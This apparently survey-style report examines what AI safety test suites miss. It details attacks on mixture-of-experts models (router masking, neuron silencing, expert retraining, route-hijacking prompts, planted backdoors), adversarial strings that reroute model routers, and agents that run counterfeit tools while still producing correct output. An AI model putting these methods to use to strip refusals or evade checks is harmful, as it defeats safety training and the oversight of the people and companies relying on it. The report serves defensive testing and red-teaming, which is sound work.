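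Expert routers are now common in the models that safety suites test. In an MLCommons (2026) announcement about its separate training-speed benchmarks, a working-group chair says that all major new generative models of the past two years activate only part of the network at a time, often through a mixture-of-experts design.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite shows how many routes one model can have. According to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), it has 27 layers, and all but the first are MoE layers. For each token, each of these 26 layers can choose 6 of its 64 experts in C(64, 6) = 74,974,368 ways. *Beyond Routing* (2026) gives the same expert counts for the layer it examined. Two more experts in each MoE layer process every token, so they add no choices.

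If any pick in one layer could follow any pick in the layer before, the number of routes for a single token would be:

74,974,368²⁶ ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰⁴, or roughly 10²⁰⁵

Each token takes one route. If AILuminate's 12,000 prompts each drew a 500-token response, the six million tokens would cover at most six million routes, about one in 10¹⁹⁸ of the possible routes. Even within a single layer, they would cover at most 8% of the possible picks.

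Coverage looks high when testers count experts instead of routes, though neither count measures whether the model is safe. If the router spread its work evenly, each expert would process about 560,000 of those six million tokens, so the suite would exercise every expert many times and still cover almost none of the routes.

The route count is also higher than the number of routes that can occur in practice. Without an override, a route occurs only if some input leads the routers to choose it, and the choice in one layer affects what the next layer's router receives. Some designs rule out many combinations. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the full-size DeepSeek-V2 restricts each token to experts on a few devices, to limit traffic between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few layers assign experts by a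 fixed formula based only on the token's identity, so those layers can't use more distinct combinations of experts than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

Many of the remaining routes may behave alike. A layer's output is a weighted sum, and the lowest-weighted of six experts can carry at most a sixth of the weight, so swapping it for the next-ranked expert may change very little. The number of possible routes is also a poor measure of danger. By the expert numbers in the same survey, gpt-oss-120b has about 10.7 million possible expert selections per layer and Kimi K2 has about 10¹⁶, but this roughly billionfold difference doesn't imply a similar difference in danger.

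There are too many routes for testers to try them all, so they need a way to search for any harmful ones. To find out whether harmful routes exist, testers have to alter the routes and measure how much the attack success rate (ASR) changes.

### The tested endpoint may not be the customer's path

A published score applies to the endpoint that the testers queried. The company's developers reach their model through a rented gateway and a model router, and either could send a request to a different endpoint.

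Suppose the provider's best model gives violating responses to 0.1% of a suite's prompts and its cheap model to 5%. If the model router sends one prompt in five to the cheap model, and each model's rate on the prompts it receives matches its rate on the full suite, the product's rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%, about 11 times the score published for the best model. FAR.AI warns in a press release that an attacker whom one model refuses can take the request to another. A model router can make that switch without any effort from the attacker.

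The company can partly fix this by running a suite through its own gateway. Ghosh and colleagues intend AILuminate for complete systems as well as bare models, and MLCommons offers a set of practice prompts. The results would apply to the path developers use, at least during the test, but they wouldn't show which model answered each prompt, because the suite records only the response.

### Single prompts leave out long sessions

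AILuminate sends each prompt in a new conversation and receives one response. MLCommons says the safety suite excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, and it lists the same single-turn limit for the jailbreak suite. HarmBench includes 100 "contextual" behaviours that add background material to the request, but in the same prompt.

Some faults may appear only late in a coding session. For example, an orchestrator might shorten a long conversation to save space and lose the developer's instruction never to touch the live database. A larger test suite is more likely to catch a random failure, but if a component fails only after the 50th turn, even 12,000 one-turn conversations won't expose the fault.

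If a gateway that acts only after many requests counts them by account instead of by conversation, a long run of single prompts could trigger it. The judge would still have to detect the gateway's action from the text of the responses alone.

### Correct output from a counterfeit tool

An agent can deliver what the user asked for and still do damage in the process. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real case. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a tool for removing personal information from text on the user's own machine. A repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, copied the tool's description and function but also loaded software that stole information.

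One benchmark gives an agent an ordinary task, such as redacting a document or transcribing speech, and a choice of three similarly named programs. All three produce the same output. Two are harmless, but the third, a "functional counterfeit", also does something the task forbids, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agent can read all the code before it chooses, and neither the task nor the code contains instructions meant to mislead it. One checker examines the output, and a separate one examines a log of what ran inside the sandbox.

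In the main study, four models attempted 15 tasks with the counterfeit placed first, second or third in the search results, for a total of 180 trials. Every output was correct, but in 27 trials the agent had run the counterfeit. The counterfeit was listed first in all 27, which is 45% of the 60 trials where it was listed first. All 27 were also among the 79 trials in which the agent inspected only one program before choosing.

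Xu and colleagues ran 7,549 trials, including 1,500 that compared 20 model releases. Agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of those 1,500 trials and also completed the task in all 167, so a judge that checked only outputs would have passed every one.

The overall rate of 11% depends on how often the counterfeit was listed first, which was in a third of the trials. Agents ran it in 162 of 500 trials when it came first, compared with 5 of 1,000 when it came second or third. An attacker who can get a program to the top of the search results should therefore expect a success rate much higher than 11%. Mistral Large ran the counterfeit in 23 of 25 trials when it was listed first, while seven model releases never ran it in any position.

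Those seven models had perfect records partly because they could choose a harmless program instead. When Xu and colleagues removed the two harmless programs and left only the counterfeit, the models ran it in 55 of 175 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in 3 of 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25.

Telling agents to compare all three programs helped in the simplest setting, where it cut counterfeit runs from 27 in 60 to none. It helped less when the harmful line was in a file the program imported. On two new kinds of task it made almost no difference, with 25 counterfeit runs in 60, compared with 26 under the ordinary instruction to deliberate.

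Xu and colleagues prove that a better judge would not have solved the problem. Suppose a harmless run and a counterfeit run both turn input x into output y for request q. A judge that receives only q, x and y has identical information in both cases, so it must give both the same score, or the same distribution of scores if its scoring is random. If the two runs are equally likely, the judge can't tell which one it was given more than half the time unless it also receives evidence about what ran.

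Xu and colleagues built the counterfeits and made one program in three malicious, so the experiment's rates don't estimate how often agents meet such programs in real use. The sandbox log helps only if someone has specified which effects are forbidden. The trials concern tools, so they don't measure how often gateways or expert routers misbehave, but the proof also applies to other components. If a gateway copies passwords without altering the traffic, the judge gets the same request and response as it would with a harmless gateway.

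### How red-teaming narrowed to the model

These gaps fit a broader complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which argues that red teaming has shrunk from questioning a whole plan to finding flaws in a model. The history of red teaming runs from Prussian war games through Cold War simulations to the units that US agencies set up after the September 11 attacks to challenge agreed conclusions. Such red teams were supposed to question a plan's assumptions before anyone relied on it. Many AI companies instead test something they have already built, which misses the purpose, according to the paper.

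The paper proposes red-teaming at two levels. Micro-level red-teaming, which includes safety test suites, attacks the model. Macro-level red-teaming covers seven stages of the system's life, from the first idea to retirement. The coding assistant's rented gateway would come up at the design stage, when the red team should ask how someone could intercept the data and what risks each outside component introduces. A test suite that runs after the company has signed the contract is too late to influence the choice of gateway.

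The paper argues mostly from history and earlier criticism, and doesn't count how many teams work this way. Wan and colleagues found that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed report an attack success rate, but they had selected papers about text models and agents, so their figure can't establish how common the practice is. Sinha and colleagues offer better support, having found that no AI paper in their review reported scanning its target.

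The complaint that standard test suites are too narrow seems right. The remedy is hard to apply, because questions spread over seven stages don't produce a pass or a fail. The paper concedes that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI systems, and that someone still has to build tools for mapping how components interact.

### Are suites only for comparing models?

A defender of standard suites could reply that nobody designed them to test gateways, and that most of the gaps result from the need to compare models fairly. A fair comparison has to hold everything except the model constant, including the route, the endpoint and the length of the conversation. If testers varied these too, they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the models.

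This is a good defence of HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built to make attacks and defences comparable. It also explains why new suites keep the same form. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI and a US government centre. Scale had already run it on about 30 models. DualChem covers ambiguous requests that older suites neglected, but it still consists of questions for models, whose answers are then assessed.

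The defence is weaker for AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues want its top-level grade to help non-technical people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Those decisions are about whole products, including their gateways and routers. Ghosh and colleagues also say that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and MLCommons says the jailbreak suite's judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. But a buyer who sees only the grade "Good" may not read either warning.

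### What agent benchmarks add

Agent benchmarks come closer to how the coding assistant works, because the model has to use tools over several steps. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests whether malicious instructions in the material an agent reads can redirect it. This directly covers one of the company's assumptions, that text in a file or web page can't trigger an unwanted tool call. An attack succeeds when the agent does what the attacker wanted, so the benchmark measures more than the final answer.

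AgentDojo's attacks arrive as text, and it treats the components around the agent as trusted. Xu and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't offer an agent several programs with the same output and then record what the chosen one did. AgentDojo also doesn't alter expert routing or check that the gateway passed on a command unchanged. SINGED covers counterfeit tools but contains no planted instructions, and it disables the shell that a real coding assistant would use.

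Agent benchmarks close part of the gap, each a different part. MLCommons may eventually offer something broader. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a group working on a standard for agents, but it still lists only the safety and jailbreak suites as benchmarks.

### Checking a suite against the assumption table

A tester can determine what a suite covers by checking it against each row of the assumption table. A suite tests an assumption only if its run sends traffic through the component, creates the conditions under which the assumption could fail, and records something that would differ if the assumption failed. The table applies this check to the company's eight assumptions, supposing that the company runs AILuminate through its own gateway.

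| Assumption | AILuminate | AgentDojo | SINGED |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command that runs is the one the model wrote | No | No | No |
| Nobody uses the secrets that pass through the gateway | No | No | No |
| Text in a file or web page cannot trigger an unwanted tool call | No | Yes | No |
| The permission checker and the shell read a command in the same way | No | No | No |
| An approved tool still does the same thing | No | No | Partly |
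| The model on the bill is the model that answered | Partly | No | No |
| The host runs the expert routers as trained | Partly | No | No |
| Rewording does not move a request to a model that refuses less | Partly | No | No |

SINGED gets a "partly" because it shows whether a log can expose a tool's hidden effects but never changes a tool after approval. AILuminate's first two "partly" ratings depend on comparing scores with a second run, either directly with the provider or on a trusted copy of the model. A large difference would be suspicious, but similar scores would prove little because two different models can earn the same grade.

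The rewording row requires the jailbreak suite, which compares plain prompts with disguised ones. If the product's score gets worse under attack, the disguise may have caused the model to comply or the model router to choose a weaker model. The score doesn't show which happened, so the tester also needs a record of which model answered.

A "yes" means only that the suite tests the assumption, which may still be false. Where the answer is "no", the assumption remains untested, whatever grade the model received. The answer is "no" for all three suites on both of the company's highest-ranked assumptions, so the company will have to build those tests itself.

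## Testing expert routing inside a model

Suppose the company's assistant uses an MoE model that the company can download and run itself. The model's published safety score covers only its default routes, so a company that relies on that score assumes that expert selection affects cost and quality but not safety. A tester with the weights can test this assumption by changing which experts are selected and seeing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

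Several research groups have run this test or a similar one. All of them removed a large share of a model's refusals with a small change, but they disagree about how large a role the router plays.

### Comparing default and altered routes

The test needs white-box access. The tester first gives the model a set of harmful requests, with randomness switched off so that repeated runs are comparable, and counts how many it answers. The tester then repeats the requests with masks on some of the routers. A mask blocks chosen experts in one layer without changing the model's weights, so the router picks from the rest. In the four-expert layer described earlier, masking expert 3 would send the token to experts 1 and 2.

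If the model answers more harmful requests with the masks on, the new routes may be unsafe, or the masks may have broken the model. Two more runs help separate these explanations. One uses the same number of masks, placed at random, to show the effect of untargeted masking. The other gives the masked model harmless work, such as school mathematics. A model that stops refusing but can still do arithmetic is much better evidence against neutrality than one that also loses its ability to do arithmetic.

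Testers also have to check that the "harmful" replies make sense, because a damaged model often writes nonsense that an automatic judge may count as a successful attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, had three people label 150 replies from models under attack. Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, marked 30 replies as harmful that most of the labellers had rejected. A stricter rule, which also required the text to be readable and specific, made seven such mistakes.

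### Scoring routers one at a time

Jiang and colleagues choose which routers to mask by ranking them with the Router Safety importance score (RoSais), which measures how far changing one router can push the model towards agreeing to a harmful request.

For a given request, let p₀ be the probability that the model's reply begins with an affirmative word under default routing. The score uses the likeliest word from a short list that includes "sure" and "yes". The tester then masks the router in layer ℓ at random S times, always leaving the usual number of experts available, and records the new probability pₛ after each trial s. The score is the largest increase, on a logarithmic scale:

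RoSais(ℓ) = max over s of (ln pₛ − ln p₀)

For example, suppose p₀ is 0.0001 and three random masks give 0.00005, 0.0002 and 0.05. The differences in logarithms are about −0.7, 0.7 and 6.2, so the router's score is 6.2, a 500-fold increase in probability.

The score is the best result from S trials, so running more trials can raise it but never lower it. Two routers' scores are therefore comparable only if the tester gave both routers the same number of trials. Jiang and colleagues used 20 trials per router, a tiny sample of the possible selections.

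A high score doesn't necessarily mean a harmful answer. The highest average in the study, 8.60 for a router in Mixtral-8x7B, corresponds to making an affirmative opening about 5,400 times as likely. If the opening's initial probability was one in a million, it would still be only about half a percent likely. A reply that opens with "sure" may also go on to refuse.

Testers can therefore use the score to choose routers for a fuller test, in which the model writes whole replies and a judge reads them. In each of the four models Jiang and colleagues tested, the high scores were concentrated in a few layers, but these layers differed between models, so a tester has to score each model separately. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring the routers and choosing a mask for one of them took about 100 seconds per request on data-centre hardware.

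### Masking five routers

Jiang and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring routers and ran the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as harmful only if it gave specific details. Without masking, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave harmful answers to 15% of the requests. Masking five of these routers, with the same masks for every request, raised the rate to 79%. Masking five routers at random raised it to 24%.

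| Model | Default | Same five masks for every request | Five masks chosen per request | Token-by-token search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15% | 79% | 46% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | 68% | 81% | 91% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 34% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7% | 37% | 63% | 88% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite had by far the largest increase from a common set of masks, so the 79% is a best case for the attacker. Oddly, masks tailored to each request did worse on this model than common ones. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the masks interfere with each other. A mask that worked well alone may fail once an earlier router has changed.

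The token-by-token search, F-SOUR, avoids this problem by testing each change on top of the earlier ones. It averaged 90% across the four models. It also had up to five attempts per request, with a second judge deciding when to stop, but a single attempt on DeepSeek-V2-Lite still reached 85%. These results show that a harmful route exists for most requests, but not how often a model would take one by accident, because the search was looking for such routes.

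Masks chosen using AdvBench, a different set of harmful requests, still produced an ASR of 69% on JailbreakBench, so the masks were not just fitted to the test questions.

General damage to the model explains part of the 79%. With five routers masked, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 56% to 34%. With two masked, its accuracy stayed at 56% while the ASR reached 53%. The 53% is therefore better evidence than the 79% that expert selection affects safety separately from general ability.

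The neutrality assumption is therefore false for these four models. All four are fairly small and old by 2026 standards, so a buyer can't use the results to judge how much a current flagship model depends on its routes.

### Removing refusals inside the experts

In *GateBreaker* (USENIX Security 2026), Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues left the routers alone and altered the experts. They looked for neurons, the small units inside each expert, that were much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then silenced them while the model ran. This affected an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers.

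Across eight models with published weights, the average attack success rate rose from 7.4% to 64.9%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 1.6% to 80.2%, and the larger gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 69.0%. Average scores on five tests of language and reasoning fell by between 2.4 and 6.6 percentage points. Some models' scores fell further than these averages. For example, DeepSeek-MoE's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 75.1% to 51.3%.

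Four of the eight models tested have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. In Huawei's OpenPangu model, silencing neurons in the shared experts alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 6.1% to 50.2%, while silencing those in the router-selected experts alone raised it to 24.9%. Qwen1.5-MoE had a similar pattern. In DeepSeek-MoE and Tencent's Hunyuan, silencing neurons in the router-selected experts had the larger effect. Changing routes never bypasses a shared expert, so a test that only changes routes could make some models look more resistant to attack than they are.

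Zhang and colleagues took a third approach and retrained between five and eight experts per model, less than 1% of its parameters, with the routers frozen. On five open-weight models, the average share of replies that a classifier marked as harmful rose from 3.1% to 78.6%. The share after retraining was 50.5% when they counted only harmful replies that were also readable and specific. Average scores fell by 5.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, and 7.5 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

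The choice of experts was important. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, retraining the chosen experts gave an attack success rate of 61.5% under the strict rule, compared with 8.2% for the same number of random experts. Retraining every expert gave 68.5% but cut the model's MMLU score from 58.3% to 15.2%.

A frozen router's choices can still change after retraining, because altered experts change the inputs to later routers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the routes before and after retraining. On coding and translation tasks, the original and retrained models shared about seven of their top eight experts per layer. On harmful requests, they shared 5.66. Zhang and colleagues call this routing largely preserved, which seems generous because more than two of the eight experts had changed.

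### Do refusals have their own route?

Zhang and colleagues also compared routes in unmodified models. In one experiment, they gave each model a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and recorded which experts processed each text. The two texts shared 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight most-used experts per layer, depending on the model. Refusals of different harmful requests shared only 5.3 to 6.7.

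Another experiment compared harmless coding tasks with and without an added instruction to refuse. The two versions of each task shared about seven of their top eight experts. Coding and translation tasks that both included the instruction shared fewer than three. Changing the topic therefore affected routing much more than switching from helping to refusing.

A third experiment compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites on nearly the same topic. Routing differed within these pairs, but less than half as much as between random pairs of requests. This is the weakest of the three experiments, because it used only seven handwritten pairs and some of the rewrites also shifted the topic, in one case from hacking a government database to protecting it.

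Zhang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that routers select experts mostly by topic, and that refusal may come from inside the experts a topic would activate anyway.

In *RouteHijack*, Xu and Belguith (2026) also compared refusals with harmful answers to the same requests but reached a different conclusion. They measured how often each expert in DeepSeek-MoE ran in the two kinds of text. Most experts ran about equally often in both, but for a distinct minority the rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. They describe this as a functional separation between experts associated with refusal and those associated with harmful answers.

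The two sets of measurements are compatible. If an expert processed 60% of the tokens in refusals and 45% of those in harmful answers, Xu and Belguith would record a 15-point difference, while Zhang and colleagues could find it among the eight most used experts in both cases and record no difference. Combining the tokens of a whole reply could also hide a change in its first few words, the part RoSais analyzes.

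So the evidence supports the claim that routing mostly follows topic, but it leaves room for routing to have some part in refusals.

### What each experiment can establish

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (Jiang and colleagues) | Which experts a few layers could use | All weights | Refusals depend on which experts run |
| Silenced neurons (Wu and colleagues) | Activity inside some experts | All weights and the routers' rules | Refusals depend on a small part of what experts compute |
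| Retrained experts (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights of five to eight experts | Router weights | An attacker can remove refusals without steering the router |
| Route comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | Only the text | The whole model | Topic moves routes more than refusing does |

The first three results are compatible. If a refusal requires a token to reach certain experts and those experts to work normally, an attacker can prevent the refusal by interfering with either the routing or the experts.

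Researchers disagree about whether models contain dedicated safety experts. Xu and Belguith believe they do. Wu and colleagues doubt it, because the experts used most on harmful prompts were also used heavily on harmless ones. Their attack's average success rate also rose from 37.0% to 64.9% as they included more experts. Zhang and colleagues needed only a handful, but refusal could depend on those experts without being produced by them. The evidence currently favours Wu and colleagues' view that refusal is spread across many commonly used experts, with a different arrangement in each model.

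Zhang and colleagues also argue that forcing tokens onto unfamiliar routes tends to spoil the output. The fall in mathematics accuracy with five masks supports this claim. The token-by-token search is evidence against it, because the search reached an ASR of 90% even with a judge that required specific answers. Crude changes to routing seem to damage the output most.

Comparing ASRs across papers is not a reliable way to rank these attacks. Two groups tested SteerMoE, an earlier method that switches experts on or off, on the same Qwen3 model. Xu and Belguith report an ASR of 0%, while Zhang and colleagues report 47.5% with their loose rule and 14.0% with their strict one. The two groups used different harmful requests and different judges, and each was comparing SteerMoE with its own method.

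### Who can reach the router

Masking a router takes the access of a host or an intruder, unless the model is open-weight and runs on the attacker's own machine.

People with this much access have easier ways to cause harm. A malicious host could swap in a model that never refuses, or write whatever it liked into the reply. Someone misusing a model at home could download one without safety training. Deliberate masking by the company's host is therefore a fairly unlikely threat.

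Accidents may be a better reason to test. A host might remove experts to save memory, or update its serving software in a way that changes some expert selections. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmful routing changes could occur naturally, and their random masks roughly indicate the risk. On JailbreakBench, random masks raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's ASR from 15% to between 21% and 24%. With only 100 requests, that difference could be chance. The increase was clearer on AdvBench, from 2% to between 14% and 20%. The targeted masks produced far higher rates, but a company would still want to know about a change of this size.

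One test in the assumption table is to compare the host's refusal rates with those of a trusted copy. A jump from 15% to 79% would be obvious after 20 or 30 requests, so a short test can rule out a change that large. A short test could miss a rise from 15% to 24%, because detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 requests to each copy.

Someone may also have changed the weights before the company downloaded them. They could retrain a few experts, as Zhang and colleagues did, and publish the result as a convenient copy of a well-known model. Checking that the router weights match the original wouldn't detect this, so the tester should compare a checksum of the whole file with the developer's. A checksum wouldn't reveal silenced neurons, because that attack alters the running program and leaves the file intact.

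Customized versions of a model can inherit its weaknesses. Wu and colleagues identified neurons in gpt-oss-20b, then silenced the same ones in a version that someone else had adapted for Italian. This raised that version's attack success rate from 0% to 82.4% without a new search for neurons.

### Attackers who can only send text

Two papers from May 2026 examine whether an attacker can influence a model's routers through the prompt alone. Both assume that the attacker prepares the text on an open-weight model, with full access to its internals, and then sends it to a related model as ordinary input.

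*MISROUTER* (Fei, He et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models and six hosted services. When the attack text was prepared and used on the same open-weight model, the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, ranged from 5.0% to 80.0%. On the hosted services, the attack alone had an ASR of 0% to 10%, compared with 0% to 6.7% for direct requests with no attack.

The paper's headline result for hosted services is much higher, an average success rate of 39.7% compared with 20.8% for existing attacks. The 39.7% comes from combining Misrouter with FFA, an older attack that relies on the wording of the prompt. The 20.8% is an average over four older attacks, one of which almost never worked on these services. FFA's own results in the paper's table average about 35%, so adding Misrouter raised the success rate by roughly five percentage points. On the Mistral and DeepSeek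 services, FFA alone already succeeded at least 83% of the time.

Even this small gain may not come from routing. Misrouter raised the ASR on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 0% to 6% on AdvBench, but Microsoft describes Phi-4 as a dense model, which has no experts to choose between. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-4o mini, another of the six. Fei and colleagues found that some older attacks, which ignore routing, moved the routes further in the intended direction than Misrouter did.

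Xu and Belguith report larger effects with RouteHijack. Across seven open-weight models, the average ASR rose from 7.1% to 69.3%, with a low of 34.7% for Phi-3.5-MoE and a high of 89.1% for DeepSeek-MoE. General ability fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The same text raised the average ASR from 27.7% to 61.2% on five sibling models that it was not prepared on. These siblings came from the same model families, so the result is weaker evidence about hosted services than Fei and colleagues' tests are.

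RouteHijack reduced the weight on experts associated with refusal by an average of 29% at the end of the prompt. In Hunyuan, however, this weight rose by almost 5%, and the attack still succeeded on 72.2% of requests. Xu and Belguith think the routes shifted later, once the model had started to comply. Their attack also discourages refusals directly, so it is hard to tell how much of its success depends on routing.

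For the coding assistant, an attack of this type is another jailbreak. A tester who includes such prompts in the test suite can detect the attack's effect in the replies without access to the routers. The tester needs white-box access only to find out whether routing caused the effect, which matters when choosing a fix.

### Triggers planted before release

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. BadSwitch, a method from NeurIPS 2025, builds a backdoor around expert routing by tying the trigger to the experts that process it. In the related BadMoE attack, described by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker poisons experts that rarely run and prepares a trigger that activates them.

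Comparing default and altered routes would probably miss such a backdoor, because ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger. Masks might force a poisoned expert to run, but its behaviour without the trigger may look normal. A tester can list the experts that almost never run on a large, varied collection of text, since BadMoE hides its changes in experts like these. Some will be harmless specialists, so the list is only a starting point. A matching checksum doesn't rule out a backdoor if the attacker tampered with the model before the developer published the file.

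### When one user's tokens displace another's

Providers save money by processing many users' requests in one batch. In some MoE designs, batching lets one user's request affect another user's answer.

The problem arises when each expert has a limited capacity. Suppose an expert accepts at most four tokens per batch, in order of arrival. If one user's request supplies all four, the next user's token has to skip the expert or go to a different one, even though it would have reached the expert if its prompt had been processed alone. Neither user can see that this has happened.

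Hayes and colleagues (2024) used this dependence to attack other users' results and the availability of the service, as Wu and colleagues summarize it. They demonstrated the attack in a toy setting. Yona and colleagues (2024) recovered the text of another user's prompt from a model in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If an attacker's guess matches the victim's text, the guessed token and the real one can get equal scores, and the way the software breaks the tie affects the attacker's output. Their demonstration used a two-layer model, far smaller than commercial models.

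Whether a current system is vulnerable depends on its serving software as well as its model. One user's tokens can affect how another's are routed if experts choose among tokens from several users, or if a capacity limit covers a whole batch and displaces the overflow. This can't happen if every token goes to the experts it scored highest, regardless of how many other tokens go there. According to DeepSeek's 2024 technical report, DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during training or use. Capacity limits are still in use elsewhere, though. Wu and colleagues found capacity-aware routing in Hunyuan-A13B, which Tencent released in June 2025. A service that uses such routing isn't necessarily vulnerable, since its host could give every expert enough capacity for any batch.

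A company that runs its own model can test whether other requests in a batch affect expert routing by sending a fixed prompt alone, then in batches with different requests, and recording which experts are selected each time. Small differences may come from rounding, which can vary with batch size and change the choice between two nearly tied experts. Large differences that depend on the content of the other requests would be a reason to change the serving software. A customer of a hosted service can't control the batches, so it has to ask the provider whether customers share expert capacity.

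### What the defences cost

Jiang and colleagues tested one simple repair on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They found a set of harmful selections in five layers and permanently blocked the experts involved. The success rate of GCG, an automated prompt-based attack, fell from 38% to 2% on JailbreakBench, but only from 54% to 34% on AdvBench. The success rate of TAP, another prompt-based attack, fell from 60% to 44% on JailbreakBench and from 66% to 52% on AdvBench. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell by between four and six percentage points.

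A company that runs its own copy might accept this for a chatbot but perhaps not for a coding assistant, which relies on careful reasoning. Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the blocks could adapt to them. The blocks also don't protect against a malicious host, who can remove them.

Protective instructions in the prompt gave mixed results in the same study. One method, prompt adversarial tuning, cut the ASR of the five common masks from 79% to 16%, but reduced that of the token-by-token search only from 94% to 90%.

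SafeMoE instead discourages a model's routes from drifting during fine-tuning, so it could suit a provider that lets customers train their own versions. When Zhang and colleagues tried their expert-retraining attack on three models, SafeMoE lowered the average ASR under the strict rule from 61.2% to 46.2%. They argue that it leaves the experts themselves unprotected because it preserves only the routes to them.

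Better training might remove the weakness instead of working around it. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the routes during safety training so that rarely used experts also learn to refuse, and Wu and colleagues suggest spreading refusal across more experts. Neither group has tested its proposal. Fei and colleagues expect that strengthening every weak expert would take substantial resources and undermine the efficiency that makes MoE models attractive. They also considered sending more tokens to experts associated with refusal, which can make the model worse at other tasks. In their evaluation, neither approach stopped Misrouter.

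Wu and colleagues also propose that providers monitor the model's internal activity or compute checksums of critical layers while it runs. This could catch an intruder or a faulty update. It wouldn't protect the company from a dishonest host, because the host would run the checks and report the results.

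## Testing the router that chooses which model answers

The coding assistant's model router makes one choice per query, whereas an expert router makes a choice for every token. The model router chooses the strong model if the query's complexity score reaches the threshold τ and the weak model otherwise. A tester can study the model router without seeing inside it, because it outputs only the choice of a model.

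The router is a classifier, so it can waste money by choosing the strong model for a query the weak one could have handled, or send a hard query to a model that will fail on it.

### What the threshold trades

Suppose ten queries arrive. The weak model can handle six of them, which score 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. It would fail on the other four, which score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. An answer costs 1 cent from the weak model and 10 cents from the strong one.

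| τ | Queries sent to the strong model | Total cost | Easy queries sent to the strong model | Hard queries sent to the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 10 | 100 cents | 6 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 64 cents | 3 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 46 cents | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 28 cents | 0 | 2 |

No threshold routes all ten queries correctly, because the hard query at 0.30 scores below three of the easy ones. An operator who can't accept any failures has to set τ at 0.30 or lower and pay at least 73 cents.

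Suppose someone finds text that adds 0.5 to the score of any query. With τ at 0.55, all ten queries go to the strong model and the cost rises from 46 cents to 100. Text that subtracts 0.5 sends all ten to the weak model, which fails on four.

The threshold can also fail without an attacker. Shafran and colleagues tuned theirs on chatbot conversations so that about half of the queries would go to the strong model. When they reused it on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model. A company that tunes its router on chat and then connects a coding agent could similarly end up paying for the strong model far more often than it planned.

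### Control plane integrity

A control plane is any system that coordinates several models. Shafran and colleagues judge its integrity, meaning its resistance to hostile queries, against a policy, which is a rule about which queries may go to which models. For example, at most a fraction ε of n queries may reach the strong model:

(1/n) Σ 1[m_j = strong] ≤ ε

Here m_j is the model that answered query j, and the bracket equals 1 if that was the strong model and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins by submitting queries that break the rule. In a harder version of the game, the attacker starts with a given set of queries and has to reroute them without making the answers worse.

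The definition covers only what is written in the policy. For example, a limit on the strong model's share doesn't stop a harmful request from reaching a model with weaker safeguards, so the company needs a separate rule for that.

Shafran and colleagues tested four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project. The first compares a query with past queries whose best model is known. The second uses matrix factorization to learn numerical profiles of queries and models, which it then matches. The third is BERT, a small text classifier, and the fourth is a Llama model that rates a query's difficulty.

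With white-box access, the attacker searches for one short nonsense string that raises the router's score for any query, then puts it in front of every query. The search took 6 to 31 minutes on average on one graphics processor, depending on the router. Telling the router that a query was complex did not work well.

With the strings, 73% to 100% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong model instead, depending on the router and question set. The share was at least 90% in ten of the twelve combinations, and no query moved from the strong model to the weak one.

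The answers generally stayed as good or got better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model was much better at mathematics. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two models were almost equal, and accuracy changed by at most five points. In a few replies, the model remarked on a jumble of characters but still answered the question. The operator therefore can't expect bad answers to reveal the attack, though it does show up as a higher bill.

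Black-box results varied much more. The attacker prepared a string for each query on one of the four routers and used it on another. Depending on the pair of routers, this rerouted between 11% and 96% of the MMLU queries, and between 48% and 100% of those in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 of their strings on commercial routers in late 2024, using 72 questions. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong model and multiplied the cost by about 1.7. On NotDiamond, which already sent 82% of queries to the strong model, they moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. On OpenRouter's automatic router, nine of the 40 strings moved every query from Llama to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from 3 cents to 25 cents, and the others had no effect.

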